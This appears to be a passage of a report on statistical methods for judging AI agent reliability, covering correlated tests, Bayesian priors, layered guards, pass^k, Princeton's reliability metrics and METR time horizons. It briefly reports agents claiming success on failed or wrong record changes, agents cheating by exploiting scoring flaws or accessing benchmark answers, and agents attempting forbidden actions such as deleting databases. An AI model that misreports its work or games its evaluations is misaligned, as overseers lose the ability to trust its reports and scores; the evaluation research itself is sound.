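Test questions often come in families, such as 25 rewordings of one request, and a model that fails on one member of a family is more likely to fail on the others. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide as much evidence as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this correction is only an approximation for rare failures. On real AI tests, *Adding Error Bars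 to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for families of related questions can make error bars more than three times as wide. Offsetting a threefold increase would take about nine times as much data.

Repeating the same question does not solve the problem, because the answers may not be independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models each read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals ten times. They obtained 267 usable results but put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. GPT-5-mini made no errors in its 90 runs. Its failure rate would be below about 3.3% if those runs were independent, but the bound rises to 28% if they count as only nine tests, one per chemical.

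For tasks with several steps, what test results show also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the start, it can make 169 attempts before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, but if it keeps its progress, it can make only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in use than in the test, which the test does not check.

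#### Model updates

Every update to a system puts the earlier evidence of its reliability in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty fix can make a system worse by any amount, so engineers can't assume that a repaired system is at least as reliable as before. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the reason for the update.

Frequent updates therefore limit how low a failure rate a company can show for its current model. Suppose a company checks 10,000 tasks a day and updates the model every 30 days. It can check 300,000 tasks per version, so even if it finds no failures, it can only support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. A company that rents a model from another developer may not know when the model has changed, unless it can choose to stay on one version.

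Some of the old evidence can carry over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that count an older version's safe operation as evidence for the new one, for example by assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption needs its own evidence. A developer can run the same tasks on both versions, but 30,000 tasks will probably not reveal a new fault that appears less than once in 30,000.

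### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian inference lets assessors count evidence from before the test. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results come in. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which assessors state only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

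Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 tasks, and earlier evidence makes an assessor 80% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 100,000. It puts the remaining 20% just above the limit, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After n clean tasks, the odds that the system is within the limit are:

**(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × e^(n × (0.0001 − 0.00001))**

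An assessor who starts 80% confident needs about 17,000 tasks without a failure to reach 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. Starting at 90% lowers the number to about 8,300, but starting at 50% raises it to 33,000, so a weak prior doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. The assessor must also start out confident that the failure rate is below the limit by some margin. If the assessor were 80% confident only that the rate was no higher than the limit of one in 10,000, the least favourable prior would place that 80% exactly at the limit, and no number of tasks without a failure would raise the confidence above 80%.

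*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing self-driving cars need to a feasible amount, but that confidence is hard to justify. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small protective program contains no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for self-driving software because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The argument doesn't work for language models for the same reason.

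More revealing tests can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a skilled team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when even an unsafe model fails on only one in 1,000. But the team has to measure its success rate on models known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report this rate.

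### Layers that fail together

Independent layers of protection seem to reduce the amount of testing needed the most. In the earlier example, an agent and its permission system each failed once in 10,000 times, so both failed together about once in 100 million. Testers could check each layer with 30,000 trials instead of testing the whole system 300 million times.

A small overlap destroys most of this benefit. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the agent fails, the same cause also disables the guard:

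**1% × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in a million**

The system now fails about 100 times as often as multiplying the layers' failure rates would imply. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would not help. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a shared weakness makes several layers fail together.

Layers can fail together even if different people build them and they share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors in the hardest 1% of cases and none elsewhere. Each misses one error in 1,000 overall, so if their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss one in a million. If their misses are independent only within the hard cases, both miss 1% of the errors there, which is one in 10,000 overall. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 versions of a program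 on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A long test may not reveal that versions of a program tend to fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

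A company could check the overlap by collecting the agent's real failures and seeing whether the guard catches them. Showing that the guard misses no more than 1% would take about 300 failures, which would take around 3 million tasks to collect. The combined result would support a limit of one in a million, but the rule of three requires the same number of tasks to support that limit directly, so this method saves no time. The company can save time by staging forbidden attempts for the guard to block, but only if they resemble the ones the agent would really make.

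Voting among several AI models has similar limits. On chemicals with more than one hazard statement, Tunctürk and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, while Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A majority vote of the three failed once in 70 runs, which is much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best model alone. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and they calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, this would eliminate most of the vote's advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

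### Near misses and staged release

Minor failures are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. American roads have about 174 reported crashes for every death, based on Kalra and Paddock's figures. Self-driving cars would need to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that they match the human crash rate, but 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate. However, a low crash rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is similar for people and machines. A car that avoided almost every scrape in a car park but failed to detect pedestrians at night would look much safer than it was.

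An agent's blocked attempts at a forbidden action, such as deleting a database, are useful near misses. A company can notice within days if they become more common. But to estimate how many databases it will lose, it also has to know how often the block fails.

Staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a conservative estimate of the chance of failure-free operation determines how far the next stage can go. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that chance falls as the stage gets longer. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, a system has a 91% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, but only a 50% chance for the next 10,000.

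Expanding use in stages works best when people notice failures quickly and can tolerate a few. If a failure goes unnoticed, the company will count it as a success and expand too soon. An update between stages weakens the case for expanding, so a cautious company would reduce the new version's use until that version has its own record.

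## Measuring consistency over repeated test runs

An average success score does not show whether an agent that has completed a task once will complete it again. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their test runs. One completes the same half of the tasks every time, while the other has an even chance on every task. Testers can tell the two apart only by running each task several times.

### Two ways to count repeated attempts

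*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

**pass^k = pᵏ**

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, since the chance that it fails all eight is 1 in 100 million. But the chance that it succeeds all eight times is only about 43%.

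pass@k suits work where someone can check results cheaply and throw away the failures, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. It also suits misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that gives in to 1% of attempts will give in at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as paying refunds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service.

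The 43% figure assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of completing each task. If it always completed the same nine tasks out of ten and never completed the tenth, its pass^8 would be 90%. Testers therefore have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. This gives 50% for the steady agent and 0.4% for the erratic one, whereas raising their shared average of 50% to the eighth power would give 0.4% for both.

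The steady agent's advantage depends on the same tasks coming up again. If eight customers each send a task chosen at random, either agent has a 0.4% chance of completing all eight successfully, until the company learns which tasks the steady agent can't handle.

With few runs, raising the observed success rate to the kth power tends to overestimate pass^k. Suppose an agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%. If it is tested twice, squaring the observed success rate gives 37.5% on average. The standard method avoids this bias by calculating the share of all possible sets of k observed runs that contain no failure. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, about 35% of the possible sets of eight contain no failure, whereas raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%.

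Extra runs can't replace extra tasks, as the test with chemical hazard statements showed. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average score, but the correct figure was 7.3 points.

### Repeated runs on recent models

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A run counted as a success only if the agent left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes.

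Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times, so a nine-point gap in average score became a 30-point gap in pass^20. Opus 5 is much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed only about one task in 3,500 all 20 times. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so a few successful demonstrations would be very misleading.

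pass^k counts each failed run as one failure, but some failures were more harmful than others. In about 80% of failed runs, the main problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, it changed a record wrongly, occasionally while reporting success.

Tests in other fields have found similar variation. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models each attempted 73 simulated aircraft emergency tasks three times, and 31% of model-task pairs produced both successes and failures. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59% of runs, but Qwen completed 51% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 43% for Gemini. For ten of the models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task, so those models could often perform the steps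 they had omitted.

How much results vary also depends on the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran the same 50 tasks repeatedly and found that results varied on 18% of them for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage data analysis. On its "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents failed each task at least once in three attempts, and the same failures tended to recur. Running such a task again or taking a majority vote would help little.

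Companies can reduce some of this variation without changing the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible causes: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and plans that differ between runs. Clearer instructions would address the ambiguity.

### Twelve metrics from Princeton

pass^k covers only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure the rest of what a deployer needs to know. They surveyed fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, found four recurring concerns, and defined twelve metrics for them, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

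| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether repeated runs use similar kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether repeated runs take actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
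| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives when data formats or field names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy survives when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
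| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent completes a task without breaking a rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The formula for outcome consistency uses p, the share of runs of a task that succeeded:

**outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²**

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2, but its score would approach 0 as the number of runs increased.

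Prompt robustness compares two success rates:

**prompt robustness = success rate with reworded instructions ÷ success rate with the original ones**

The score can't exceed 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 68% when testers reword its instructions scores 0.85. Because the formula compares totals, an agent still scores 1 if the rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

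#### Confidence

To measure predictability, the testers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. If c is that confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

**Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²**

A stated confidence of 90% costs the agent 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. (The usual Brier score leaves out the "1 −", so that lower is better.)

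An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. One that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it failed. Its Brier score is 0.79, calculated as one minus the mean squared error so that higher is better. If it reported 95% after every success and 30% after every failure, the score would be 0.97.

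Discrimination matters most when people can review only part of an agent's work. Suppose an agent fails on 200 of 1,000 tasks and its users have time to check 200. If the agent were always less confident in its failures than in its successes, users could catch every failure by checking the 200 least confident results. If its confidence were unrelated to success, they would catch about 40.

#### Safety

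The safety score uses the relation between frequency and severity described earlier:

**safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity**

An AI judge, GPT-4o, checks the record of each run for rule violations, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check. Each violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity.

In results published in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, one agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.53, and still scored 0.97 for safety. If it had broken rules twice as often, its safety score would have fallen to 0.94, and an average over all four dimensions would have fallen by less than 0.01. The overall reliability score therefore excludes safety and averages only consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate hard constraint.

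### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

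Each model ran every task five times. The testers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so differences between runs came from sources such as tiny rounding errors on the provider's servers. They also tried five rewordings of each task, changed data formats and injected faults into tool calls. The final version of the study corrects an error in the consistency formula and blocks several ways agents could access GAIA's answers.

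Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The three companies' models had similar scores.

The overall score conceals some larger changes. The table compares the most accurate agent on the tracker with one of the least accurate.

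| | Less accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency, all metrics | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The more accurate agent got the same result much more often, but its actions and costs varied more, so its overall consistency barely improved. It would still be an improvement for a company that cares only about results, but not for one that needs the agent to follow the same procedure every time, perhaps for auditors.

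Most of the difference in overall reliability comes from the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated agent with no discrimination scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The overall score therefore depends more on accuracy than intended.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Claude, although most models remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence there was no better than chance at identifying failures. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat better than chance at this, but discrimination did not improve and got worse in some recent models. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance.

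Most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but they differed much more when the instructions were reworded. The fault test may have been too easy, however. The testers injected a fault into 20% of calls, and the study's published pseudocode retries each affected call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. With those settings, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

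The newest models also broke fewer rules in the τ-bench tasks. Errors with money, such as wrong charges and refunds, remained the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, but the test is too small to show how rare. A model with no serious violations in its 130 ordinary runs could still have a true rate of 2.3%, or about 11% if the five runs of each task count as one.

These results mostly concern malfunction, but one of the rules checks whether a customer can talk the agent out of following company policy, which is a mild form of misuse.

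Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, one set of supporting software for each, and an AI judge that can make mistakes. An outside review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, adds that both benchmarks are general-purpose, while fields such as healthcare have stricter requirements and different failures. Its other objection is that an agent's stated confidence can change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues used stated confidence because ordinary customers can't see inside the models, so the scores reflect the information a deployer would have.

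The reviewer's concern about equal weights is harder to answer. A bank would care far more about harmful errors than about varying costs, and the study offers little guidance on choosing weights, though it does advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes that approach, reporting the metrics separately without an overall score.

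### Whether reliability follows from capability

Rabanser and colleagues, as noted earlier, argue that greater capability would remove the need for separate reliability metrics only if it produced an agent that never failed. They expect agents to fall short of that for some time, because researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. They add that an agent can do well on a benchmark and then fail when a user phrases the request differently.

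The objection becomes strong for consistency well before an agent is perfect. An agent's pass^8 can't be lower than its average success rate raised to the eighth power. At 90% accuracy it could be as low as 43%, but at 99% it must be at least 92%, and at 99.9% at least 99%. Very high accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency on the tasks in the test, but it doesn't limit how severe the failures are, since the one failure in 1,000 could be a misspelt name or a deleted database.

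Some recent evidence supports the objection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on tests of diagnosing system failures. Moving from Luna to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in only some runs fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. On these tasks, the stronger model's main benefit was more consistent success.

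Other evidence suggests that developers can improve a model's consistency without enabling it to solve many new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. Its average success rate rose from 52% to 61%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally. The success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though many of these changes could be chance. A company that upgraded because the average was higher might therefore find the new version less reliable on a task it needs.

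Separate metrics can also remain useful after accuracy stops distinguishing between agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the Princeton metrics to five versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, after scores on the CORE-Bench benchmark had reached their ceiling. It argues that agents with the same accuracy can still differ substantially in consistency and in how well their confidence predicts success.

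Capability and consistency often improve together, but the link is too weak for a deployer to infer one from the other. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. They didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, so their results don't show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has since narrowed.

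The pace of future progress is also disputed. In their summary for general readers, Rabanser and colleagues concede that a straight-line extension of the trend would reach perfect reliability within a few years. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. If so, going from 90% to 99.999% takes four steps of roughly equal difficulty, even though the first removes 90% of the failures.

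### Minimum scores

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into full use, but they do not derive these minimums. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues told the US government that the minimum scores should depend on the use. A chatbot that handles payments, for example, needs higher scores than an internal research assistant. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that testers should set the minimum scores before the runs begin, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

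A company could derive a minimum success rate from its own workload. Suppose an airline's agent handles 200 refund requests a day and the airline wants a 95% chance of getting through a day without an error:

**p²⁰⁰ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.974%**

The agent must fail on no more than about one request in 3,900. By the rule of three, showing this would take nearly 12,000 representative requests without a failure, about 90 times the 130 ordinary runs that each model completed on τ-bench.

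## Task length at a given success rate

Once a company has chosen a minimum success rate, it needs to know how long a task its agent can complete at that rate. A *time horizon* is the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. The length is the time a human expert would need, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates, mostly for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

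### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, using tasks of very different lengths. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about 3 seconds, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. In January 2026, METR expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228.

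METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow ones. For example, the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5 hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate.

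Each agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the results, and staff review runs in which the agent may have cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

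Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, meaning the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR takes the 80% horizon to be the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

When a task is as long as a model's 50% horizon, the model's success rate on that particular task can be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated test runs can distinguish steady agents from erratic ones, and these results place GPT-5 between the two.

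### The latest horizons

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than a threefold increase each year.

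Models did much worse on the work in the update that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code or mathematics because a program can check the answers. Such training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The 3.6-month doubling is therefore poor evidence about such work.

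The 80% horizon is more relevant to deployment than the 50% horizon, and it has been much shorter. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. This is not a METR measurement. It was converted into METR's units from scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The estimate looks too high if the best models' 50% horizon is about 40 hours. In METR's past measurements, the 50% horizon was roughly five times the 80% horizon, which would put the 80% horizon at about 8 hours.

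### A half-life for AI agents

Deployers often need success rates far above 80%, so they would have to extrapolate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to do it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes, however far it has already got. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, just as a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

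**chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)**

If a long task is a chain of steps and one failed step ruins the whole task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this assumption, an agent's horizon at success rate p, meaning the length of task it completes at that rate, is its 50% horizon multiplied by ln p ÷ ln 0.5. For 80% this factor is 0.32, so a 40-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 13 hours at 80%.

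Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a bigger drop than the factor of about three that an exponential curve gives. Ord argues that the difference is within the margin of error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, and that exponential curves fit METR's data about as well as logistic curves. But small differences between the curves at 80% become large at higher success rates. The table extends both curves from a 40-hour horizon, with METR's logistic curve set so that the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

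| Success rate | Ord's half-life model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 47 seconds |

An agent that can do a week's work half the time may therefore fail as rarely as once in 1,000 tasks only on jobs that take a person a few minutes or less. Beyond 99%, each tenfold cut in failures divides the horizon by ten in Ord's model and by nearly 15 in this version of METR's curve. The disagreement becomes very large with the February estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, where METR's curve would give a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds and Ord's would give nearly 13 minutes.

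Differences between tasks could explain why the measured drop is larger than Ord's model predicts. Ord notes that some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others, and that averaging over them makes the success rate fall quickly at first and then more slowly as tasks get longer. For example, if half the tasks are 20 times as risky per minute as the other half, the 80% horizon is 4.7 times shorter than the 50% one, close to what Kwa and colleagues found. A 40-hour horizon at 50% would then be about 21 minutes at 99%. A company that could identify the risky tasks and assign them to people would get a much longer horizon on the rest.

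Ord also points out that people's success rate falls more slowly than a half-life predicts. Human experts succeeded on about 50% of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from their own mistakes, or the slower decline may come from averaging stronger and weaker experts.

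### Why METR has no 99% horizon

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, since rare failures only show up reliably in large samples. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. If scoring errors made even 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons even at 95%.

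METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 207 and 204 days, respectively. Ord's model would explain this, because in it halving the risk per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate. On that model, a tenfold cut in failures at a given task length takes about two years if horizons double every seven months, and about one year if they double every 3.6 months. At that faster rate, the best agents would reach 99% on 40-hour tasks about 22 months after they reached 50%. METR's curve from the table gives 28 months, so the two models differ much less on dates than on today's 99% horizon.

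However, the similar trends at 50% and 80% are weaker evidence than they seem. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on limitations that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the curve can become flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the agent does no worse on short tasks. A change in the 80% horizon may therefore reflect the shape of the curve more than a change in reliability. The last 1% of failures may also have different causes from the rest, such as ambiguous instructions, and may not become rarer at the same pace.

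### How well the trend survives reanalysis

Statisticians and independent analysts have rechecked METR's data, and their results support the rapid growth more than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

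ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, that could also bias the doubling time, because the harder tasks would appear shorter than they should.

The evidence for human completion times is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Changing the task suite also shortened the time horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

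By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 13 months. The estimate was higher until METR fixed a mistake in its model. The fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to a note on METR's modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The November update added longer tasks, which should help, although long tasks are the most expensive to time with people.

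Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal proportional increases in the horizon are equal improvements. They used data from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did. The biggest corrections were to models from the GPT-4 era, and the strongest models' curves hardly changed.

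This makes a 99% horizon harder to measure, since most of the 99% figures calculated above lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If success barely changes over that range, a tiny error in the measured success rate could move the horizon from one end to the other. Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent under the simpler model. So many failures recur on the same tasks, as they did in *DMAIC-Bench*.

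Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason why the link between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four trends that matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. A company can reasonably plan for agents to manage longer tasks soon, but it should not rely on a forecast of the 80% horizon to decide when to remove human review.

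### What a time horizon means for deployment

Companies can't apply METR's horizons directly to their own work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, though they improved on those at a similar pace. METR also measures task length by how long the work takes people who are new to it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to do the same jobs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may only match what an experienced employee does in 7 to 24 minutes.

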